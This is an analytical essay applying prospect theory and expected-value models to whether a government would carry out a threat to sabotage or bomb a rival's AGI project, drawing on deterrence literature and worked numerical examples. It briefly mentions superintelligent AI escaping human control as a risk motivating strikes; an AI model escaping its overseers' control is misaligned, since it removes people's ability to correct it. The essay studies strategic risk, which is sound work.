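# Prospect theory and the decision to strike a rival's AI project

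## The threat to strike and what expected value says about carrying it out

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people choose between risky options. Its best-known finding is that people facing a certain loss will often gamble to avoid it, even on terms they would refuse if they stood to gain. Political scientists have since used the theory to explain why leaders run large risks to keep what they have.

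Prospect theory might apply to a decision that has not yet arisen. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, and a government that watches a rival country approach it may expect to lose power. Suppose the government has threatened to attack the rival's AI project and the rival continues anyway. The government must then attack or back down. Prospect theory suggests that the looming loss would push its leader toward attacking. How much this push adds depends on what a leader without it would do. The usual standard for that is expected-value reasoning, which means weighting each outcome by its probability and choosing the option with the best total. Attacking is sometimes the better option by that standard too.

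### Why a state might fear a rival's AGI

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how AI systems that help with AI research could speed up the development of better systems, which would then speed up research further. Researchers call this loop an intelligence explosion. It could allow the first country with AGI to reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, before anyone else caught up. That country might then hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position.

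A country that can answer any attack with a nuclear strike is ordinarily hard to coerce, however far it has fallen behind. Some fear that advanced AI would remove this protection. Rendall and colleagues collect scenarios in which that could happen, which include AI that finds and destroys submarines and mobile missile launchers, and a missile defence that stops every incoming missile.

Every step in this argument has its doubters. In a chapter on the nuclear question for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues, according to Rendall and colleagues, that countermeasures could thwart such schemes and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Other writers expect espionage to wipe out any lead quickly. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security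 (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assumes for the sake of argument that AGI arrives but still questions whether dominance would follow automatically. A state would have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons or influence at a tolerable cost, and might fail.

A leader does not have to accept every step in the chain to be alarmed. Even a modest probability of losing national independence may be enough to make a leader consider an attack.

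### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a theory of deterrence on this fear in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under MAIM, each state expects its rivals to sabotage any bid it makes for AI dominance, so none makes one.

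A state can act against a rival's AI project at several levels of escalation. The lowest is espionage. Next comes covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders degrade a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. Above that are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and near the top are physical attacks that destroy the data centres. Here, "strike" means any action above espionage, including covert sabotage. The differences between these levels matter a good deal to the calculations below.

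Data centres are certainly vulnerable to physical attack. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* recounts how Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East on 1 March 2026, cutting power and setting off fire-suppression systems that caused water damage. But Iran was retaliating in an open conflict by hitting commercial sites outside the United States, which is different from bombing a nuclear power's home territory to stop a research project.

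MAIM works best if nobody ever has to carry out the threat. The harder case is when the rival does what the threat was meant to prevent. Deterrence has then failed, and the threatening state must either carry out the threat or drop it. If the rival's project is already under way, the state also has to make the rival give up something it has. Strategists call this compellence and generally think it is harder than deterring a rival from starting.

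The line itself may be blurry. *Superpowers and AGI* allows that AGI's emergence might not be discrete or observable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, objects to MAIM partly on the ground that there is no obvious threshold for attack and that intelligence about the other side's progress would be unreliable. Unlike a tank crossing a border, a training run that produces a much better AI researcher may look from outside like the run before it. The question of carrying out the threat arises only once the threatening government is satisfied that its rival has crossed the line.

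### The simplest expected-value rule

Four quantities describe the choice:

- L is the loss the threatened state would suffer if the rival gained dominance.
- q is the probability that the rival gains dominance if nobody interferes.
- p is the probability that a strike averts this, in a case where it would otherwise have happened.
- C is the expected cost of striking, including retaliation.

Holding back carries an expected loss of q × L. Striking costs C for certain, in expectation, and still leaves the chance that the strike fails, so its total is C + (1 − p) × q × L. The strike is the better option when its total is the smaller of the two, which reduces to

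p × q × L > C.

If L is 100 units, q is 0.4 and p is 0.5, the strike removes 20 units of expected loss, so it is worth making if it costs less than 20 units. Nearly all the disagreement about MAIM is about the inputs to this calculation.

The size of L depends on what a leader thinks the rival wants, since domination could mean worse terms in trade and diplomacy or the end of self-government. Rendall and colleagues add the danger that humans lose control of the superintelligence altogether, in which case no country dominates another. A government that takes this danger seriously has a reason to stop even a well-meaning rival, and the same reason to stop its own programme.

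The probability q combines the chances that the project reaches AGI, that AGI delivers a decisive lead, and that the lead outlasts imitation and theft. If each step has even odds given the one before, q is one in eight. Outsiders will struggle to do better than guess. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, and that existing measures of its capabilities are imprecise. Beliefs about AI also differ between countries. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), expects China to track American AI closely and competently. But it notes that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States doubt that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will scale up to superintelligence. A leader who shared that doubt would put q near zero even with perfect intelligence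 about American data centres.

The size of p depends on whether a strike averts the rival's dominance or only delays it. A rival that loses its data centres keeps its researchers and their knowledge, and it can build again, perhaps with more money and more secrecy than before. If a strike delays the rival by two years and its lead then returns, p is small unless the attacker can use those years to catch up or negotiate. Repeating the strike means incurring C again. Timing adds to the problem, because p tends to fall as q rises. Early on, the rival's project offers fewer targets and has produced less that could survive an attack, but the evidence that it will lead to dominance is thin. By the time the evidence is strong, the rival may have copied its best models to many places. *Promoting Stability* argues that neither the United States nor China has the means to carry out a threat of physical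 attack without using nuclear weapons.

The cost C varies most, from a wasted piece of malicious software to a nuclear war. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Jacob Stokes, lead author of the CNAS report, who thinks cyber sabotage "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and considers missile and bomb attacks the most dangerous option. *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, a response to the report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, likened the use of force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism and noted that both countries have nuclear weapons. An indignant newspaper article is weak evidence of what Beijing would do, but it is some evidence that Chinese leaders would find it hard to leave a bombing unanswered.

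The rule gives different results for different kinds of strike because p and C change from rung to rung. With q × L still at 40, covert sabotage that works one time in ten and costs 1 unit has a net value of 3. Bombing that works half the time has a net value of 5 if its expected cost is 15, and of minus 5 if its expected cost is 25. A government could therefore sensibly choose sabotage but refuse to bomb at the higher cost, which is one reason to distrust any claim that states "would" or "would not" carry out MAIM.

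Even when survival is at stake, the size of L does not settle whether to strike, because a strike can also put survival at risk. Suppose the harm from bombing, C, comes mainly from a probability w that it starts a general war, and that such a war would be as bad as domination. Then C equals w × L, L cancels, and the rule becomes p × q > w. With p at 0.5 and q at 0.4, the attack makes sense only if the risk of general war is below 20 per cent. With p at 0.3 and q at 0.125, that risk must be below 3.75 per cent.

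If a state has publicly threatened to strike, backing down may lead others to disbelieve its next threat. The value of the credibility it would save, R, therefore counts as a benefit of striking, and expected value favors a strike when p × q × L + R > C. Scholars disagree about how much rivals infer from a state's backing down. Once the threat has failed, deterring the present project is no longer a benefit, so a threat that was worth making can easily turn out not to be worth carrying out.

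### When a rational state attacks first

A preventive attack is an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger, made when no enemy attack is imminent. It differs from pre-emption, in which the attacker believes the enemy is about to attack. Jack Levy's "Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War" (1987) explains that a state that expects to grow relatively weaker may prefer to fight now rather than risk a later war on worse terms or bargain later from weakness. In Levy's account, other considerations can outweigh this motive, so decline by itself does not produce war.

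In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), Fearon explained why a declining state with this motive might attack instead of bargaining. War is destructive, so both sides ought to prefer a deal that reaches the same division without it. But Fearon argued that the rising state cannot bind itself to such a deal. It may promise to be generous once it is strong, but it will then have no reason to keep the promise, and the declining state knows this today. Robert Powell's "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) generalised the point and showed that the problem depends on a shift in power that is large and fast compared with what the states can transfer to each other in the meantime.

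A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates the argument. Two states divide something worth 100 this year and 300 over all later years. A war now would give the winner everything and reduce each side's payoff by 20. The declining state would have a 60 per cent chance of winning today, but only a 10 per cent chance after its rival gets AGI.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 400 − 20 = 220. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole 100 this year, and after that it can insist only on what a war would then bring it, 0.1 × 300 − 20 = 10. Peace is worth at most 110, so it attacks. The rising state expects 0.4 × 400 − 20 = 140 from the war, so both would do better with a binding division of 240 to the declining state and 160 to the rising one. But nobody can enforce the later payments, so the deal falls through.

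If the shift is slower, so that the declining state's chance of winning drops only from 60 to 50 per cent, peace is worth up to 100 + 0.5 × 300 − 20 = 230. That is more than the 220 expected from attacking, so the state does better by not attacking. The rule p × q × L > C is the same comparison without the bargaining.

On the assumptions that worry people most, AGI fits Powell's condition well. An intelligence explosion would shift power quickly and by a large amount, and by definition nobody can hold a state with a decisive strategic advantage to its word. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply this reasoning to the United States. They argue that those who urge a race to superintelligence assume it would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are rational actors bent on survival, and that these same assumptions imply a race raises the risk of great-power conflict.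 Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might itself help countries make binding commitments, but it would have to do so before the shift in power and before the other side decided to attack.

A leader who weighs gains and losses evenly can still order a preventive attack, so such an attack is not in itself evidence for prospect theory. Stronger evidence would be a leader striking even though p × q × L is less than C. Such cases are hard to identify because leaders tend to be in a loss frame under largely the same conditions in which the rational theory already expects preventive attacks, when a rival is rising and their own position is weakening. A leader is in a loss frame when all the available outcomes look worse to him than the state of affairs he thinks he is entitled to.

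### How likely a strike is

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state would not tolerate a rival building AI that threatened its survival, and that sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the situation among AI powers. They think L is enormous and p is fairly high, and they can point to rungs of the escalation ladder where C is low. Their argument is most persuasive for covert sabotage and much less so for bombing, where C includes the risk of nuclear war.

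*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, gives formal support for the pessimistic view. It models the United States and China as players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither did. Suppose, for illustration, that mutual restraint gives each country 3, mutual sabotage gives each 1, and one-sided sabotage gives the saboteur 4 and the victim 0. Sabotage then gives a country 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival sabotages. Both therefore sabotage and end up with 1, though mutual restraint would have produced the highest economic growth.

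Root then adds repeated play, the option of a pre-emptive strike and "wonder weapons" that come from AGI breakthroughs, and finds that each makes the competition worse. The result for repeated play is surprising because, in the textbook version, the prospect of future punishment can sustain cooperation between two players. That prospect may not work in a race whose winner might never face punishment. Root finds conditions for cooperation only after including accumulating risks to everyone, such as misuse or AI that escapes human control.

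The model's equilibrium follows from how it ranks the payoffs. Ranking one-sided sabotage above mutual restraint assumes that the benefits of sabotage outweigh its harms, which is the point in dispute. In the one-shot game, both sides also choose at once, but a state deciding whether to follow through on a threat already knows what its rival has done.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), from a different group at RAND, were less alarmed. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they worked through three scenarios and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats the finding. Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes their framework's four variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*: the character of the expected shift in power,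 the effectiveness of the available preventive strategies, the costs of those strategies, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. The second and third variables correspond to p and C, and the other two help determine q and L.

In this framework, the risk depends on what leaders believe about AGI. The odds of attack are highest when they expect explosive growth and a decisive military edge, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever comes first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that has fallen behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack. Burdette and Demelash also suggest lowering the risk by dispersing and hardening data centres so that no small group of sites is critical. This reduces p and makes striking less appealing. Even their bleakest case is conditional. Leaders might gamble on force if they thought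 it could prevent domination without "escalation to a general war that could guarantee the same fate", a judgement that amounts to comparing p × q with w.

One of their findings fits poorly with MAIM. They think states are relatively more likely to start a preventive war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. MAIM assumes that a laggard strikes the leader in desperation, but here the more likely attacker is the state already ahead. The rule suggests a possible reason. A state with AGI knows at first hand what the technology can do, so it has less doubt about q, and it may have better means of attack and better defences against reprisal.

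Rendall and colleagues take a middle position. They give solid reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers without experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not work. The two leading AI countries both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war with the other over an activity that looks harmless. Even so, they do not rule it out. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. They also point to Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China and the United States might fight over in any case.

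The most defensible of these positions seems to be the one that treats the rungs separately. It holds that covert sabotage is a real possibility, and that an attack on a nuclear power's data centres is unlikely unless that power's leaders have first convinced the other side that AGI means domination. But these are mostly estimates of whether an attack happens at all, and the chance of one after a rival has defied an explicit threat could be quite different. A government that issues such a threat probably cares more than most, and it will lose something by backing down. On the other hand, a rival that continues has presumably concluded that the threat is a bluff, and it may have good reason to.

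## How prospect theory predicts the choice between a certain loss and a gamble

The rule p × q × L > C weights every unit of loss equally and uses probabilities without adjusting them. Prospect theory drops both assumptions. It also measures outcomes as gains or losses from a starting position, whereas expected-value reasoning considers only the state's final position. These changes alter how likely success must be before a leader would strike, and some of them make a strike less attractive.

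### Editing the options

*Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) divides a decision into two phases. In the editing phase, the person reorganises the options into a simpler form. In the evaluation phase, the person assigns a value to each simplified option and chooses the highest-valued one.

A leader deciding whether to bomb a rival's data centres would face far more possible outcomes than anyone can keep in mind. Editing might reduce the decision to a choice between waiting, which means falling behind, and striking, which might prevent that. The leader may ignore whatever the two options have in common, such as the cost of competing with the rival in later years, and may treat a remote danger as impossible.

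Editing also sets the reference point, the state of affairs against which the leader judges an outcome as a gain or a loss. A position worth 60 units is a loss to a leader who considers 100 normal and a gain to one who considers 40 normal. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992) that no formal theory of the editing phase was available. Anyone applying prospect theory to a real leader therefore has to infer the reference point from other evidence. An analyst who chooses it after seeing the decision can make almost any decision fit the theory.

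### Values and decision weights

The 1992 paper revised the theory and put numbers on it. For a gain or loss of x units, measured from the reference point, the value is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses.

Because the exponent is below 1, each further unit counts for a little less than the one before. A loss of 100 units is 2.5 times as large as a loss of 40, but under this formula it is only 2.24 times as bad. This favours gambling for a person facing a loss, because the extra damage from a failed gamble seems smaller than it is. The multiplier 2.25 represents loss aversion, meaning that a loss weighs 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size.

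A decision weight then takes the place of each probability. For a probability r, the weight is

D(r) = r^c ÷ (r^c + (1 − r)^c)^(1/c)

with c = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The curve is steep near zero and near certainty and flatter in between. A rise in the chance of disaster from 0 to 5 per cent therefore makes a large impression, and a rise from 45 to 50 per cent hardly any.

Tversky and Kahneman estimated these parameters from the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. A computer showed each student a gamble and seven certain amounts, and the student said whether each amount was better or worse than the gamble. A second list, with more closely spaced amounts, then narrowed down the amount that the student found equivalent to the gamble. The table gives the median equivalent amounts for gambles with some chance of losing $100, and the weight that the formula assigns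 to each probability.

| Chance of losing $100 | Average loss | Certain loss the median student found equally bad | Decision weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 | $8 | 0.11 |
| 25% | $25 | $23.50 | 0.29 |
| 50% | $50 | $42 | 0.45 |
| 75% | $75 | $63 | 0.63 |
| 95% | $95 | $84 | 0.85 |

A student who would give up at most $42 to escape a 50 per cent chance of losing $100 prefers that gamble to a certain loss of $50, and so is risk seeking. When the chance of losing $100 is only 5 per cent, the student becomes risk averse and would give up $8 to escape an average loss of $5. For gains, the students were risk averse when winning was likely and risk seeking when it was unlikely. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies.

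The parameters are medians, and individual students were inconsistent. When students faced the same gamble again in a later session, their two answers correlated at only about 0.55 across the group. Kowert and Hermann, in *Who takes risks?* (1997), found that some people were particularly unlikely to take risks when facing losses, and argued that students of conflict must consider a leader's character as well as the frame. The calculations that follow assume a leader who chooses as the median student did, because the formulas don't support anything more specific.

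### A certain loss against a strike

Suppose, for illustration, that a state's position is worth 100 units. If the state waits, its rival's AGI will certainly reduce that position to 60. If it strikes and succeeds, its position stays at 100. If it strikes and fails, the rival retaliates and reduces its position to 0.

A strike with a 60 per cent chance of success leaves the state with 60 on average, the same as waiting. A leader going by expected value should therefore strike only when the chance of success exceeds 60 per cent.

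For a leader whose reference point is 100, waiting is a loss of 40, with a value of −2.25 × 25.7, or about −58. A failed strike is a loss of 100, with a value of −2.25 × 57.5, or about −129. A successful strike leaves the leader at the reference point, which has a value of zero. The leader is indifferent between waiting and striking when the decision weight on failure is 25.7 ÷ 57.5, or about 0.447. Under the formula, that weight corresponds to a failure probability of 48.8 per cent, so the leader strikes if the chance of success exceeds about 51 per cent.

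The students' raw answers give nearly the same figure. The students judged an even chance of losing $100 to be about as bad as losing $42 for certain, so a certain loss of $40 should match a slightly less than even chance of losing $100.

The two rules lead to different choices only in the range from 51 to 60 per cent. At 55 per cent, striking leaves the state with 55 units on average and waiting leaves it with 60, but the leader strikes anyway. An error of a few percentage points in an intelligence estimate could easily be as large as this whole range.

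### Loss aversion can discourage a strike

In this example, the leader's threshold of 51 per cent does not depend on loss aversion, the tendency for losses to hurt more than gains please. The multiplier of 2.25 applies to both the certain loss and the loss from a failed strike, so it cancels, and a multiplier of 1 or 5 would give the same threshold. Loss aversion therefore does not explain why the leader gambles here, though writers often use it to explain gambles of this kind.

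The willingness to gamble comes from the curvature of the value function and from the decision weights. If only the curvature applied, with probabilities taken at face value, the threshold would be 55 per cent. If only the weights applied, with losses counted in proportion to their size, it would be 59 per cent. The combined effect is larger than the sum of the two because the curvature makes the leader accept a higher chance of failure, and the weighting formula understates the chance of failure more heavily when that chance is higher.

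Loss aversion matters once a choice mixes gains with losses. Tversky and Kahneman found that people would typically accept an even chance of losing $100 only if they had an equal chance of winning about $200. A leader can face a mixed choice over the same strike. Suppose he has already adjusted to a world in which the rival has AGI and his state's position is worth 60. Waiting then brings no loss. A successful strike would be a gain of 40, and a failed one a loss of 60.

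For this leader, the weighted value of gaining 40 must exceed the weighted value of losing 60, and the loss-aversion multiplier applies only to the loss, so the probability of success he requires rises to about 86 per cent. With the same curvature and weights but no loss aversion, it would be about 66 per cent, so loss aversion adds about 20 percentage points. Although the physical outcomes are the same for both leaders, one who feels that his state is losing its place will take a slightly worse bet than expected value allows, while one who has accepted the new balance will refuse a bet that is much better than even.

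The effect of a loss frame also depends on how much the state would lose by waiting. In the next table, the reference point and the loss from a failed strike both stay at 100, and only the certain loss varies.

| Certain loss from waiting | Chance of success needed on expected value | Chance of success needed under prospect theory |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 82% |
| 40 | 60% | 51% |
| 70 | 30% | 14% |

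A leader facing a small loss is a little more cautious than expected value requires, but one facing a loss of 70 will take a strike that fails six times out of seven. The probability weights cause this reversal. When a gamble and a certain loss have the same expected loss, these parameters produce risk seeking only if the gamble fails more than about a quarter of the time. They therefore don't predict risk seeking by a leader who expects a bearable decline and has a fairly reliable strike available. The prediction of risk seeking is strongest for a leader who expects to lose most of what he has and sees no remedy except a strike that will probably fail, which is also how advocates of deterrence by sabotage tend to picture the state that is behind.

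### When waiting is also a gamble

So far the loss from waiting has been treated as certain. Levy, the theorist of preventive war, doubted in a 1997 article on prospect theory that foreign policy often involves a choice between a certain loss and a gamble. According to the student notes in Wikisum's *Levy*, he pointed out that leaders rarely have a risk-free option, because keeping the status quo is also risky. A rival's AI project fits his description well, because q, the chance that it ends in dominance, is less than 1.

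The effect on the example is large. In each row below, waiting loses 40 units on average, so the expected-value threshold is about 60 per cent. The reference point stays at 100.

| What waiting brings | Chance of success needed under prospect theory |
|---|---|
| A certain loss of 40 | 51% |
| A 95% chance of losing 42.1 | 59% |
| An 80% chance of losing 50 | 64% |
| A 40% chance of losing 100 | 60% |

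If the coming loss is 95 per cent likely instead of certain, nearly all of the leader's extra willingness to strike disappears. The decision weight on a 95 per cent chance is only 0.85, so he gives considerable weight to the possibility that the rival will fail. With an 80 per cent chance of losing 50, he is more reluctant to strike than expected value implies, because waiting has become an attractive gamble in which he can hope to avoid the loss altogether.

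In the last row, waiting and striking risk the same loss of 100, so any leader who prefers a smaller chance of that loss will choose the option less likely to cause it. The curvature and the weights do not affect this choice, and the threshold returns to exactly 60 per cent.

Prospect theory gives the strongest reason to expect a strike when a leader regards the loss as certain, and only a weak reason while he still doubts that the rival's project will lead to domination. He might become certain on good evidence, such as seeing the rival's AI improve itself at great speed. He could also become certain too soon through editing, by simplifying "very likely" to "certain". If he waits for good evidence, the strike's chance of success will probably have fallen by the time he has it.

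### A small chance of catastrophe

The example has left out the danger that a strike on a nuclear power could set off a catastrophe. Suppose the chance of this is 5 per cent, and that the strike otherwise averts the loss of 40. A nuclear exchange could destroy far more than the position in dispute, so the loss in a catastrophe may exceed 100 units. How large can that loss be before the leader decides not to strike?

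On expected value, a leader should refuse the strike only if the catastrophe would mean a loss of more than 800 units, because a 5 per cent chance of losing 800 equals the certain loss of 40. For a leader with a reference point of 100, the formula turns the 5 per cent chance into a weight of 0.111, more than twice the actual probability. He therefore refuses any strike whose catastrophe would mean a loss of more than about 484 units. For catastrophes between 484 and 800, the loss frame makes him more cautious than expected value would.

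The curvature still makes the gamble more attractive here, because it makes very large losses feel less than proportionally bad. Alone, it would raise the limit to about 1,204 units, while the weights alone would lower it to 359. Together they put the limit at 484. The result is again similar for the students, who judged a 5 per cent chance of losing $100 to be as bad as a certain loss of $8. At the same ratio, a certain loss of 40 units would match a 5 per cent chance of losing 500.

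A real strike could succeed, fail in an ordinary way, or fail catastrophically. With three possible outcomes, the difference between the 1979 and 1992 versions of the theory matters. The 1979 version transformed each probability separately, so it could predict that people would choose an option plainly worse than another. The 1992 version ranks the losses from worst to least bad and applies the formula to the probability of a loss at least as bad as each one. Each outcome's weight is how much the transformed probability rises when that outcome is included.

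Suppose a strike has a 75 per cent chance of success, a 20 per cent chance of a failure that loses 100 units, and a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that loses 300. Its expected loss is 20 + 15 = 35 units, less than the 40 lost by waiting, so expected value favours the strike. Under prospect theory, the catastrophe has a weight of 0.111. The 25 per cent chance of failure or catastrophe has a weight of 0.294, which leaves 0.182 for ordinary failure. With these weights, the strike seems as bad as a certain loss of 43, so the leader waits, although in the simpler example he would have accepted a strike with barely a 50 per cent chance of success.

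Some evidence suggests that people overweight small probabilities even when a lot is at stake. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata with students in Beijing. In the best-paid condition, the students earned about three times their normal monthly income in one session, yet they still valued a 5 per cent chance of winning at about three times its average payoff. But the experiment involved gains rather than losses, and its stakes were far smaller than the survival of a country.

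The prediction of caution is also fragile because it depends on how people treat very small probabilities. The weighting formula fits the students' choices reasonably well for probabilities between 5 and 95 per cent, but Tversky and Kahneman warned that people may greatly overweight a very small probability or neglect it altogether. They also limited their claim about caution towards unlikely losses to outcomes that are not extreme. A leader who treats a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war as zero will accept that risk however destructive the war would be. Another leader with the same estimate may be preoccupied with it. The theory does not predict which way a leader will respond, so it can support opposite forecasts when the risk of general war is small.

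### O'Neill's objection to the units

All of these thresholds depend on the assumption that outcomes such as "the rival has AGI" can be placed on a numerical scale. The game theorist Barry O'Neill (1998), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, argued that most international decisions have no such scale, and that many statements about leaders' attitudes to risk are therefore meaningless.

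In economics, people are risk seeking or risk averse relative to a neutral person, who is indifferent between a gamble and its average payoff. An even chance of $200 or nothing pays $100 on average, so anyone who prefers that gamble to a certain $100 is risk seeking. Calculating the average requires an interval scale, on which equal steps represent equal amounts of the thing measured. Dollars form such a scale, because the steps from $2 to $3 and from $5 to $6 both add one dollar. Lives lost and the unemployment rate also qualify. A state's position after a strike combines security, prestige, alliances and domestic support, and there is no evident way to measure it in equal steps.

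O'Neill shows that the same preferences can be labelled both risk-seeking and risk-averse, even when outcomes are measured on perfectly good scales. He imagines someone who invests $10,000 for ten years at an uncertain interest rate and who values a rate i at i to the power 1.5. If the rate is equally likely to be 6 or 14 per cent, she values the gamble as much as a guaranteed 10.4 per cent. That is above the average rate of 10 per cent, so she appears to like risk. But the average sum after ten years is about $27,490, which corresponds to a guaranteed rate of 10.6 per cent. She would prefer that sum to the gamble, so measured in dollars she dislikes risk. The reversal holds for rates above about 6 per cent, a condition O'Neill does not mention.

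The strike example has the same weakness. Suppose a second analyst agrees about every fact but values the state's position after the rival gets AGI at 45 units instead of 60. Waiting then means losing 55 units, and the expected-value threshold for striking falls to 45 per cent. A leader who requires a 51 per cent chance of success is risk-seeking on the first analyst's numbers, as prospect theory predicts, but risk-averse on the second's, for which the theory predicts a threshold of about 30 per cent. Without a reason to prefer one analyst's numbers, his behaviour is not evidence for or against the theory.

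O'Neill applied this criticism to the political scientist Robert Jervis, who suggested in 1992 that leaders would tend to order a pre-emptive strike where the standard expected-utility model predicted that they would cut their losses. O'Neill replied that no standard model of a leader's utilities exists. Strategic analyses can estimate the weapons destroyed or lives lost, but these are only part of what a government considers in choosing between peace and war. He also noticed that researchers tended to find risk seeking in decisions that had turned out badly, such as the Bay of Pigs invasion, which substitutes hindsight for the missing expected-utility calculation.

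O'Neill says in a footnote that much of the objection also applies to loss aversion, since "twice as bad" requires a scale too. It applies less to probability weighting, because probabilities have a natural scale. But an observer who sees a leader make only one choice cannot tell whether the leader misjudged a probability or valued the outcomes differently.

O'Neill proposed two definitions of risk attitude that do not require a scale. One uses a choice between "both or neither" and "exactly one". Suppose a government might lose its military lead and its most important alliance. One policy gives an even chance of losing both or neither. Another guarantees the loss of exactly one, with each equally likely to be lost. Each loss has a 50 per cent chance under either policy, so it does not matter which the government fears more. A government that picks "both or neither" is risk seeking in losses.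 An observer can classify the government this way knowing only that losing both is worse than losing either one alone.

Combined with a model by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, this definition reproduces prospect theory's prediction. In Luce's model, the disutility of two losses together is somewhat less than the sum of their separate disutilities. If each loss has a utility of −4 and the pair has −7, an even chance of losing both or neither averages −3.5, which is better than the −4 of losing one for certain. For gains the model implies the reverse, and people prefer to be sure of one. The decision to strike rarely takes such a simple form, though, and a country's losses may interact. An alliance may matter most to a state that has already lost its military lead. Losing both would then be worse than the sum, and the government would accept the certain loss of one for reasons unrelated to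 its taste for risk. O'Neill illustrates the opposite case with a pair of shoes, since anyone would rather gamble on getting both than be sure of one.

His other definition compares leaders with each other, or one leader with himself at another time. When two leaders face the same choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, the one who would accept a lower chance of success is more willing to take risks. This definition involves no units, but it supports only relative conclusions. Britain and France may have been more willing to take risks than the United States when they intervened at Suez in 1956, but that does not make them risk seeking in absolute terms.

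The prediction about reference points still holds in relative terms, because on both scales a leader demands better odds once he accepts the rival's AGI as the new normal. His required chance of success rises from 51 to 86 per cent on the original scale and from about 30 to about 74 per cent on the second analyst's scale, so the size of the increase depends on the units.

Even this comparison is inconclusive, because a leader who strictly maximises expected utility also has a lowest acceptable chance of success, and it falls if he comes to see domination by the rival as worse than he had thought. If a cabinet record showed that a president once demanded an 80 per cent chance of success and later settled for 50, a change of reference point would explain it, but so would a more alarming intelligence report about the rival's intentions. To tell them apart, a historian would need evidence that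 the president's view of the outcomes had stayed the same while his idea of the normal state of affairs had changed.

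## What a leader would count as the loss

A leader will want either a 51 per cent or an 86 per cent chance of success before he strikes, depending on what he regards as normal. Prospect theory takes this reference point as given. Levy (1997), in *Prospect Theory, Rational Choice, and International Relations*, called the theory "a reference-dependent theory without a theory of the reference point".

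The gap does little harm in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the reference point by wording the question. Telling people that a treatment has a 90 per cent survival rate, instead of a 10 per cent mortality rate, changes their choices. But a head of government must work out what the options are and what to compare them with, and Levy thought this step could conceivably explain more of what leaders do than how they then weigh the options.

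Levy's example is Saddam Hussein, who invaded Kuwait in 1990 and then refused to leave under threat of war. Saddam may have come to regard Kuwait as his own, so that withdrawal felt like a loss worth gambling to avoid. Or he may still have measured gains and losses from his position before the invasion, and found that position so bad that he preferred to risk war. Both accounts fit his refusal to leave. Levy concluded that unless analysts can identify the reference point without looking at the behaviour they want to explain, they cannot test the theory and it explains nothing.

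The application to AGI has the same weakness. The forecast that a loss frame will produce a strike assumes that the leader will measure outcomes from his current position or a better one. This assumption about psychology is not part of prospect theory.

### Where the reference point might lie

Mellers and Yin (2023) point out in *Reference Point Theory* that most psychological theories of risky choice take the status quo as the reference point and treat it as neutral. Collins lists other possibilities in *Reference dependence*, including goals and recent expectations. For a state watching a rival approach AGI, the plausible reference points are the present balance of power, the lead it expected to hold, the position it aspires to, and peace.

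The first three are easy to compare using the strike from the earlier example. Waiting leaves the state with 60 units, a successful strike leaves it with 100 and a failed one with 0, so striking has the higher expected value only if the chance of success is above 60 per cent, whatever the reference point. The figures of 130 and 200 below are invented. The last row shows a leader who has already accepted the rival's AGI.

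| Reference point | Waiting | Successful strike | Failed strike | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present balance (100) | Loss of 40 | No change | Loss of 100 | 51% |
| Expected lead (130) | Loss of 70 | Loss of 30 | Loss of 130 | 55% |
| Aspiration (200) | Loss of 140 | Loss of 100 | Loss of 200 | 57% |
| New balance, accepted (60) | No change | Gain of 40 | Loss of 60 | 86% |

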